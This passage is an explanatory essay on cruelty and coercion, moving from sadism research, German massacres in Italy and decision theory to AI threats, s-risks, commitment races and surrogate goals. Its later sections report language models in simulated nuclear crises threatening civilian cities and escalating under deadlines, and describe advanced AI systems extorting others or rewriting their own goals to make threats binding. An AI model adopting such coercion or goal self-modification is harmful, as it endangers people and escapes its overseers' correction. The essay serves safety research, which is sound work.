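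Hitler's treatment of the officers who tried to kill him in July 1944 seems to have been cruelty both as a means and as an end. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, report that he had the plotters hanged from piano wire and their deaths filmed. The executions may have deterred other officers, but his minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film repeatedly, which could not have deterred anyone. Speer's account may be unreliable because he had good reason to distance himself from Hitler after the war.

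People who hide their cruelty do not necessarily want anyone to suffer. An interrogator can have practical reasons to hide torture, and a government that wants to be rid of a group may hide the killing so that its victims do not flee. People show a desire for suffering more clearly when they give something up to hurt someone and gain nothing else by it.

In a psychology experiment, students thought they were competing against someone in another room, whom they could blast with loud noise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadism*, students with various dark personality traits hurt an innocent opponent when it was easy. Only those who scored high on sadism did so when they first had to complete a tedious counting task.

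The British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* puts the number of students at 71. It also describes an experiment in which students believed they were killing bugs. Those who scored high on sadism reported less pleasure afterwards than the others, but the high scorers who killed bugs reported more pleasure than the high scorers who did not. The researchers suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for generally feeling little pleasure. A blast of noise is much milder than torture, but these experiments suggest that some people will work for a chance to be cruel.

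### German killings in Italy

In *The Economics of Civilian Victimization*, Bertazzini and Giorcelli (2022) studied 5,298 episodes from the Italian campaign of 1943–45 in which German and Italian Fascist forces killed almost 25,000 people in total. They compared places that suddenly fell within about 40 kilometres of an active front line with places whose position had not changed. They classified episodes with one death as selective violence and those with two or more as indiscriminate.

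On the day fighting began at a new front line, the chance of a collective killing in a newly affected municipality rose from below 0.1% to almost 1%, while the chance of a single killing did not change. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a different statistical method gives an increase of only 73% in collective killings, while Bertazzini and Giorcelli (2025) report a thirteenfold increase in a later version of the paper.

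The increase in killings lasted about three days and occurred mostly in places more than 30 kilometres from a division's headquarters, beyond the area its commander normally policed. It was also larger near inexperienced and poorly trained units. Bertazzini and Giorcelli conclude that soldiers killed more because officers busy with a battle could not supervise them. The German commander, Albert Kesselring, generally opposed indiscriminate killing because it could create distrust of the army and help enemy propaganda. Soldiers caught killing indiscriminately could be executed, though officers often left them unpunished.

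Poor supervision explains why soldiers could kill, but not why they wanted to. The violence may have served their own interests even when it harmed the army's. At Caira in October 1943, a farmer fired on a German patrol that was trying to steal his cow. The soldiers came back with reinforcements, could not find him, and killed two other local men, one of whom they dragged behind a truck. Their motive by then was probably revenge. The increase in collective killings was also larger in urban and industrial places, where there was more to loot.

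*The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization* (Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri, 2020) offers a more strategic explanation. An army on the move has exposed supply lines and few informants, so it kills civilians to stop them from helping the enemy. Near Caiazzo, in October 1943, German soldiers saw flares rising from a country house close to their command post. A lieutenant guessed that the people there were signalling to Allied troops and had 22 civilians shot, including women and children. Costalli and colleagues found that killings increased while the Germans were retreating and fell once the front stabilised.

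Both explanations predict more killing when the front moves. Bertazzini and Giorcelli write in their summary that collective killings were relatively uncommon where partisans were active or the Allies were bombing, which would count against a strategic explanation. But when they tested whether the new front had a different effect in such places, they found no statistically significant difference. Distance from headquarters does not distinguish the two explanations either, because a remote unit is both more exposed to attack and less supervised. The timing fits poor supervision better, because Allied attacks generally grew heavier after the first few days, while the killings declined.

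Only 18 of the massacres had more than 100 victims, and commanders ordered or at least tolerated these. In the summer of 1944 Kesselring loosened the rules for fighting partisans, and German troops killed 391 people at Sant'Anna di Stazzema and 1,012 at Marzabotto. He restored the old rules in late September, partly because Mussolini had complained and partly because the killings were strengthening the resistance. One would expect a commander who saw cruelty as a means to drop it when it backfired.

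Orders from above also weaken the idea that soldiers killed only when nobody was watching. Gotica Toscana's *War on Civilians* cites a 1942 directive from Hitler that authorised "absolute brutality" against partisans and gave soldiers immunity in advance. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that a weak army loses control of its soldiers, but a strong one is more dangerous if its government wants to harm civilians.

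### Leaders who order mass killing

In *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) examined mass killings in eight places, including the Soviet Union, Cambodia, Nazi Germany and Rwanda. He concluded that they usually begin with a small group of powerful leaders, who see killing as a way to achieve their most important goals or remove the most dangerous threats to them. Much of the population need not take part or even actively support the killing. If so, people can suffer on an enormous scale even when few others want them to.

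The Wilson Quarterly's *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's later book, objects that killing was not always a last resort. The Turks deported Armenians into the Syrian desert to kill them, and Hutu extremists in Rwanda did not let any Tutsi escape. If the killers had only wanted the victims gone, they could have let them leave. The review argues that Valentino pays too little attention to the hatred and nationalism that made leaders want a country without Jews, Armenians or Tutsi.

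The objection shows that leaders can pursue a terrible end very efficiently, but not that they wanted suffering. A leader who wants a group dead might be satisfied if its members died painlessly. If so, their pain is only a means or a side effect, which it would not be for a leader who wanted them to die in agony.

Some leaders also seem to have wanted suffering for its own sake. According to Althaus and Baumann, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Such a leader might begin a purge to protect his power, which Valentino's theory could explain, and then add suffering that does not serve that purpose, which sadism could explain.

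Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook it in leaders who did more good. Political instability or extremist ideology may also explain the atrocities better than a leader's malevolence does. But they argue that an autocrat's personality can make a substantial difference, and that malevolent people are probably more willing than others to make threats.

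### How a means becomes an end

The psychologist Roy Baumeister concluded in *Evil* that most perpetrators do not enjoy what they do, at least at first. Henderson quotes him describing sadistic pleasure as "genuine, unusual, acquired only gradually". *Swords into Syllogisms*, in The New Atlantis, reproduces Steven Pinker's list of motives for violence, which includes sadism alongside dominance, revenge, ideology and practical gain.

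Milder versions of the wish to hurt are more common. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits, reports on a survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer too. But respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and some may have been thinking of someone who had wronged them.

Baumeister explains acquired sadism by how the body recovers from distress. Hurting someone is usually sickening at first, and the body responds with calming, pleasant feelings. With repetition the relief outweighs the distress, much as a frightened parachutist can come to love jumping. Henderson gives the example of middle-aged German policemen in occupied Poland who learned only on the morning of their first massacre that they were to kill civilians. They found each later massacre easier, which shows that they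 got used to killing but not that they came to enjoy it. *What is malevolence?* notes that nobody seems to have tested directly whether sadism is addictive.

Recruitment can make an organisation crueller even if no individual member becomes crueller. If 2% of people enjoy cruelty and are ten times as likely as others to volunteer for a torture unit, they will make up about 17% of the volunteers. That proportion will keep rising if the others are more likely to ask for a transfer out of the unit. The government may have set up the unit to get information, but some of its staff will want to continue the torture because they enjoy it.

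Ideology can turn cruelty from a means into an end by making it a duty. Henderson cites the writer Will Storr, who describes how Soviet officials gained status by suppressing their sympathy for victims. Someone who rises this way has reason to keep displaying harshness even when it no longer helps the cause. Henderson also quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who compared such idealists to cooks who forget the omelette and go on breaking eggs.

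### How competition favours spite

Spite, the willingness to accept a loss to make someone else worse off, can spread because it helps an agent win contests. Suppose two contestants have 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3. He finishes with 9 points to his rival's 7, so he wins if only their relative scores matter.

More rivals can make spite less useful. If a spiteful contestant ends with 9 points and his victim with 7, a third who stayed out of the quarrel wins with 10. But if the contest eliminates the lowest scorer instead of rewarding the highest, the spiteful contestant is safe. Competition therefore favours spite most when there are few rivals, or when contestants only need to avoid coming last.

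One contestant might harm his rivals only because he calculates that it will help him win, while another might simply want them to lose. Both get the same score, so a contest that selects winners by score favours them equally. Once it is over, the first has no reason to go on harming anyone, but the second may continue. Clifton notes that evolutionary theorists have studied how selection can favour spite, and warns that developers could create similar pressure by training AI systems and keeping those that do best relative to their opponents.

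Spite also makes conflict seem less damaging. Suppose each side would lose 20 units in a fight, and one side values each unit its enemy loses as much as half a unit gained for itself. That side feels a net loss of only 10, so it will turn down some settlements that it would otherwise have preferred to fighting.

### What better reasoning would change

Some people commit cruelty for gain because they overestimate the reward. According to figures Henderson quotes from Baumeister, the average American bank robbery brought in $2,664, and the police eventually caught four out of five robbers. People who understood those odds would rob fewer banks. But cruelty is sometimes profitable. Davis, Lopez-Pena and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Drivers of State Violence against Civilians*, found that violence in Myanmar's rice-growing townships increased when rice prices rose. They attribute this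 to the great imbalance of power between attackers and civilians. In a case like this, better information might only help the attackers choose where to attack.

When people are cruel out of fear, better information can often help. If the lieutenant at Caiazzo had known who fired the flares and why, he might have spared everyone in the house. Better information will not help if the fear is justified and killing would make the killers safer.

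Better information can also prevent revenge on the wrong person, or for an insult that nobody intended. Baumeister found that violent people often see attacks where others see none. When the injury is real, people may still want revenge after learning that it will not deter anyone, as the experiments with hidden punishment showed. Their circumstances may matter more than their reasoning. Pinker (2011) observes in *A history of violence* that people with other sources of self-respect shrug off insults more easily.

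Ideological cruelty usually depends on beliefs about the victims, such as the Nazi belief that Jews were conspiring against Germany. Evidence can refute these beliefs, but committed groups make that difficult. Members who already dislike another group become more hostile when they talk among themselves, and they may treat doubters as traitors. Better reasoning would help only if people applied it to the beliefs that hold their group together.

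Accurate beliefs may make a sadist more dangerous. Baumeister points out that extreme cruelty requires knowing what the victim feels, because the torturer has to find out what hurts most. Better reasoning could likewise help a spiteful person harm a rival with less sacrifice. With better reasoning, either might decide to wait if cruelty now would reduce their later opportunities, but they would still want to cause harm.

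### Whether reason can reject an end

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot choose our ultimate ends. He thought a desire was unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose the wrong means. On his view, we can reason with a man who wants his neighbour to suffer because he wrongly thinks the neighbour robbed him. If the man knows the neighbour is innocent and still wants him to suffer, he has made no mistake that reasoning could correct.

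Moral rationalists reply that some ends are themselves irrational. Immanuel Kant held that a rational agent acts only on principles it could will everyone to follow, and a torturer could hardly will that others torture him. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that someone in pain thinks other people have a reason to help. In his view, that reason comes from what the pain is like, not from whose it is, so the person should accept that other people's pain gives him a reason to help them.

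Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will feel as bad as it would on any other day. His beliefs are true and his choices fit his preferences, but most people would call him irrational. If they are right, Hume's account of rationality is incomplete.

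A sadist could answer Nagel by denying that anyone has a reason to help him, and hope that people help him anyway. He could also accept the argument and not care. The second answer matters more for predicting what a capable agent will do. Even if rationalists are right that cruelty is a mistake in reasoning, we cannot assume that everyone who reasons well will stop, because an agent would have to recognise the mistake and also be moved by it.

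*What is malevolence?* cites a study in which even people with relatively high levels of dark traits rated those traits low in likeability. Reflection could lead some of these people to resist their own cruelty, because they already have some wish to be different. Others endorse their cruelty, and reflection may only teach them to conceal it. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous malevolent people are those with enough intelligence and self-control to avoid detection.

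## Whether advanced agents would threaten suffering

An agent can threaten suffering without being malevolent, just as most kidnappers only want money. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems could also make such threats simply to get what they want, and on a far larger scale than any army has. No AI system has done this, so the concern rests on theory and some indirect evidence from language models that played the leaders of nuclear states.

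### From threats to s-risks

The argument has five steps:

1. A threat works by endangering something the target values. Anyone who wanted to coerce a machine that cared only about making paperclips would threaten its paperclips.
2. Some powerful agents may care a great deal about preventing suffering, perhaps because the people who built them do. Others could coerce these agents by threatening to cause it.
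3. Suffering may become cheap to create. If artificial minds can suffer, an agent with enough computing power could run vast numbers of them.
4. Advanced agents may be able to bind themselves to their threats more firmly than people can, for instance by rewriting their own goals.
5. Even rational agents sometimes carry out threats, because a target refuses or because both sides have made commitments that clash.

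If all five are right, one failed negotiation could cause more suffering than all the wars in history. Researchers use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when an AI system simulates people to predict their behaviour and the simulated people suffer. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, involve no powerful agent. Agential s-risks arise when an agent causes suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or vengeance, or to make an enemy yield. Threats fit this last category a little awkwardly, because a threatener would usually rather not cause the suffering.

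Baumann calls his scenarios "informed guesses" and says they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, most of which nobody has thought of yet. He also warns that people tend to treat an example that comes easily to mind as typical. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, was more confident in 2021, when it said that several agential s-risks were among the largest in expectation. Expectation here is how bad a risk would be multiplied by how likely it is, so a very unlikely disaster can rank high if it would be bad enough. The group acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree" about how likely catastrophic conflict between AI systems is.

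Nobody knows whether artificial minds can suffer, but a threat to make them suffer could work anyway. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that they can, and would give up 1,000 units of some resource to prevent the suffering if it were sure they could. It should then be willing to give up as much as 100 units. The threat could therefore work even if artificial minds feel nothing and carrying it out would hurt nobody.

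### Agents that can inspect each other

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni classify the ways rational agents end up in conflict. Most of these also apply to states: the agents keep secrets, cannot trust each other's promises, or make incompatible commitments. An agent may also be spiteful enough not to mind the conflict. Artificial agents might have much better ways of dealing with secrets and promises.

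An AI system could convince a rival of its commitments by letting the rival examine a copy of it. If the system had a weakness to hide, both sides could have copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what was needed to reach a bargain. Japan had a similar problem in 1904, when it could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its war plan. If Russia's leaders could have been copied, the copies could have studied the plan and reported only each side's odds of winning.

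Agents that can read each other's code can also make conditional commitments. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, gives the example of a program that cooperates only if the other player's code is identical to its own. Two agents that run it can trust each other even in a single encounter. Rivals could also build a joint successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. In theory, agents that can reveal secrets and make commitments conditionally always have a peaceful settlement available.

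Clifton gives several reasons to doubt that advanced agents would be transparent to each other and therefore always find a deal. Making a system transparent may take time, and a developer that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals. AI systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. Even much later, an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that nobody could discover it without running computationally demanding simulations.

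Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects similar trouble between AI systems and people, because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. He adds that enemies often limit a war by settling on an obvious line that both have reason to respect, such as sparing each other's cities. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it might fail to agree with humans on sparing civilians or treating prisoners decently, even if both sides wanted limits. Two AI systems that resembled each other would have less of this problem.

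Increasing transparency could also make outcomes worse before it improves them. Suppose the earlier threatener, which demands 10 and loses 5 whenever it carries out a threat, can now bind itself to follow through. Suppose also that targets pay if they can verify this commitment and refuse otherwise.

| Targets that can verify the commitment | Average gain from threatening | Targets harmed |
|---|---|---|
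| 20% | −2 | none, because it makes no threats |
| 40% | 1 | 60% |
| 70% | 5.5 | 30% |
| 100% | 10 | none, because they all pay |

When the share of targets that can verify the commitment increases from 20% to 40%, threats become profitable and the share of targets harmed rises from zero to 60%. If every target could verify the commitment, none would be harmed, but all would have to give in. Clifton sees this danger in partly improving credibility.

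### Agents that never give in

Nobody gains by threatening an agent that is certain to refuse. But an agent that planned to refuse, like a government facing hostage-takers, may find it better to give in once it faces a believable threat. Some decision theorists think a rational agent could still stick to its plan and refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that an agent should act as though it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test, a predictor that is right 99% of the time offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

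Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. An agent that does this averages $11,000, while one that follows functional decision theory takes only the closed box and averages $990,000.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, compare an agent that would pay a blackmailer with one that would refuse. The blackmailer predicts what each will do and threatens only the one that would pay. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose the best overall policy before taking account of what it observes, an approach known as updateless decision theory. Such an agent refuses even when facing a real threat, because a policy of refusing makes threats less likely.

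How well refusing to give in works depends on how accurately threateners predict an agent's response. Suppose giving in does an agent 10 units of harm and the threatened act would do it 100. An agent that always gives in is threatened every time and suffers 10 units, while one that always refuses suffers 100, but only when a threatener has misjudged it and is bound to follow through. Refusing is the better policy if that happens less than one time in ten. Crueller threats require threateners to be more accurate for refusing to remain better. If the threatened act would do 10,000 units of harm, such misjudgments would have to happen less than one time in a thousand.

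Many philosophers are unconvinced by functional decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed a paper on the theory for a journal, argues that the theory is wrong and explains why it has struggled to gain acceptance in academic philosophy. But the case for refusing threats does not depend on functional decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that an agent that follows causal decision theory can also commit in advance to resisting exploitation.

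Specifying what such an agent should refuse is harder. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI system could publicly rewrite its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail, but they admit that blackmail is difficult to define. An agent that insists on at least $80 when splitting $100 with another looks rather like a blackmailer. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays does not, though both are withholding something to get what they want. An agent that refused everything resembling blackmail might be unable to trade or to buy off an enemy.

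### Races to commit first

A threatener can also decide in advance to ignore its target's policy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they will give in to a credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each agent therefore has reason to commit before thinking carefully about which commitments are wise.

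In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying because they use different formulas for a fair deal. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although neither had set out to extort anything.

The formulas he mentions are standard in bargaining theory. In simple cases, the Nash solution picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the two systems are sharing 10 units of energy, and one can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each system 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3.75 to the system that can use only 6, and 6.25 to the other. If each system insists on the formula that favours it, they go to war because their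 demands total 11.25 units, 1.25 more than there is to share.

According to DiGiovanni, updateless reasoning could save an agent from merely careless commitments, because the agent could act on what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen. But when two updateless agents meet, each avoids responding to the other's demands, since doing so would weaken its own bargaining position. They are then in a game of Chicken again, and each may refuse to yield if it expects the other to yield.

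A common proposal is that an agent should demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni replies that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy or the other side adapts to the agent's policy. Yudkowsky has proposed a fallback for when each side rejects the other's idea of a fair deal. Each then offers a series of deals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. They should eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than conflict. However, an agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because an opponent with this fallback would have less to fear from making larger demands.

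In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape a commitment race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

The people who take these races most seriously do not think war is the likely result. Kokotajlo says that disastrous commitments are not the default outcome, but that the stakes justify much more thought. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because more agents will accept fair demands than extreme ones, but he objects to how confidently some people rule such conflict out.

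### Whether others would punish the threatener

Human extortionists have to worry about the police and their victims' friends. AI systems might likewise join forces to punish any agent that threatened suffering. If a threatener gains 7 units on average from each threat, a one-in-ten chance of losing more than 70 as punishment is enough to stop it.

Kokotajlo accepts that fear for one's reputation limits threats in most ordinary situations, but he gives several reasons why it might work less well among advanced AI systems. Some may be harder to retaliate against than any human. A system may also give in to a threat that a person would resist, because it may not believe that it lives among powerful agents who will bully it if it shows weakness. Miller and colleagues add that an agent that can rewrite its goals has less to lose from a bad record, because it can break a promise and then show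 its next partner that it has made itself trustworthy.

Punishing a threatener also takes resources, and each agent would prefer that another did it. Governments have the same difficulty when a foreign state takes hostages. The punishers would also have to agree on what counts as a threat, or they could fight each other, as Kokotajlo's two enemies of bullying do. Punishment by third parties therefore seems most promising where many agents of similar strength deal with one another repeatedly. It offers little protection against an agent stronger than all the others combined.

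### Whether destroying resources would be cheaper

A threatener could threaten to destroy resources, such as a power station or a fleet of spacecraft, instead of threatening to cause suffering. Nearly every agent needs resources, so this would work on many more targets, and it would not require artificial minds that can suffer.

Which threat is cheaper depends on the target. Suppose a threatener would have to spend 20 to get past a target's defences and destroy property worth 100. If it could create suffering on its own computers for 5, and the target would pay 100 to prevent that too, threatening suffering would give it the same leverage for a quarter of the cost. The target's property losses are also limited to what it owns, but a threatener with enough computing power might create suffering that the target considered far worse than losing everything.

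If the target cared little about suffering, or if its property were poorly defended, threatening the property would take fewer resources. This objection therefore narrows the argument but does not defeat it. The agents most exposed to threats of suffering would be those that cared deeply about it and had protected their property well.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot yet observe advanced agents bargaining over such stakes, but they can ask language models to play leaders in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

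Threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. Even then, they only reduced the violence. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly.

The 25% figure alone does not measure how much difference the threats made, because opponents in Payne's games might have de-escalated more or less often after conventional moves. The games' design may also partly explain the refusal to concede, because they had victory conditions and always produced a winner, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again.

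The models differed in how they treated civilians. Gemini threatened to launch nuclear weapons at its opponent's population centres unless the opponent stopped all operations. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. It never chose all-out nuclear war, but in two games the simulation's random accidents escalated its move to that level. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

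GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak per game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of games with one. A developer that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

Credible threats did not reliably keep the peace. Two copies of Claude, which generally did what they said at low levels of escalation, fought a nuclear game that ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other highly credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The games seem to have differed because the two models were credibly prepared to do different things.

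In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for a recommendation. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each model each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

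By contrast, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because his games averaged about 16 turns with two moves each, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use on every move would lead to it in nearly half of them. The rest may come from differences between the models and from facing an opponent that keeps escalating.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to a question agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may be strategically appropriate. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Advice that varies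 this much with the question is poor evidence that the models are consistently willing to coerce.

The percentages in both studies come from models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which plans its own bargaining tests, says it is unclear how well evidence from current AI systems will transfer to future ones.

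Role-play can show that a model understands coercion and will use it when a game calls for it. Gemini, for example, described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, and Nixon hoped to use his in much the same way. But a model playing a ruthless leader may only be writing what such a leader would plausibly say, which reveals little about what it would do to pursue its own goals. Neither study included an agent that could easily create suffering or a target that cared about preventing it above all else, so they don't directly test the argument that bargaining could lead to s-risks.

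## Making carried-out threats harmless

Bargaining between capable agents can still end with one carrying out a threat that both would rather have avoided. A surrogate goal, which is an added goal that redirects threats to something whose loss harms nobody, could limit the damage.

Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, after Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea to him. Baumann imagined a woman who values her life more than her money and somehow comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless platinum sphere instead of killing her.

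### Burning money instead of hurting Bob

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for this by building his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success.

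Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, that the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business, and that Alice has committed herself to carrying out her threat.

| What happens | Alice | Bob, if she threatens advertisements | Bob, if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | +$300 | −$300 | −$300 |
| The agent refuses | −$100 | −$500 | $0 |

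If the agent gives in to 60% of threats of either kind, Alice gains $140 on average whichever kind she makes. The surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss from $380 to $180, but he still loses his market as often as before because it does not stop extortion from working.

The idea could also apply to threats of suffering. Clifton gives the example of an AI system that treats a threat to simulate clouds the same way as a threat against what its overseer really values. A threatener that would have used its computers to create suffering minds could simulate clouds instead, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed.

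### Improving a game without agreeing how to play it

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a more general version of the idea, called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining goes. It is "safe" because the agents do not have to predict what would have happened without it.

This is useful in the game of Chicken. If both players are confident of winning, neither will agree to toss a coin instead. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version in which both players still have reason to accept a change. Player 2 has a third option, conceding, which gives Player 1 eight points and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces more points in total than any other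 outcome, so the players can agree in advance to use it and share the gain.

| Choices | Original payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

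No outcome is worse for either player, and every outcome is better for at least one of them. The agreement also leaves their incentives unchanged, because every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In both versions, a player does better by daring if the other is less than one-in-six likely to dare. Each player should therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game, even if the two disagree about how that game would have ended.

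An agent that refuses all threats may do better than one with a surrogate goal, but if Alice misjudges Bob's refusal policy, he loses the full $500. Refusing also hurts Alice, who can no longer extort anything. Baumann warns that threateners might therefore punish agents for adopting such a policy, and would aim the punishment at what those agents really care about. A surrogate goal gives Alice no such reason to punish Bob, since it doesn't leave her worse off. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying any tougher policy, so that it can deflect the punishment.

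### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats in the same way as ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and had to correct most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

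The models were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. They were about two years old when the paper appeared, and current models are far more capable. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones, so these instructions partly determined the models' baseline behaviour.

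They compared four methods:

1. In simple prompting, they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to treat the burning of money like money spent on harming the user.
2. In fine-tuning, they gave GPT-3.5 further training on surrogate threats paired with suitable responses, in some versions simply the responses to the matching ordinary threats. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
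3. In three-step scaffolding, a program asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know when it made the decision that the real threat was harmless.
4. The fourth method used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to do the rewriting. They used 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

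The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared its rate of giving in to the surrogate threat with its original rate for the ordinary threat, squared the difference and averaged the results, after correcting for chance variation. If a model gave in to the ordinary threat 50% of the time and the surrogate threat 40% of the time, the squared difference would be 0.01. An average of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about three percentage points.

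Fine-tuning produced the closest match, and the three-step method did almost as well. Simple prompting did much worse on all the models. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

A surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. Bob would not want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn by accident or by choice, but not as a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the chance that a model would try to save the money.

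| Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5, depending on the model |
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning | just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Simple prompting, without written reasoning | over 10 |

The researchers thought a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on responses to ordinary threats or on scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Simple prompting changed the responses to ordinary threats. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of the ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

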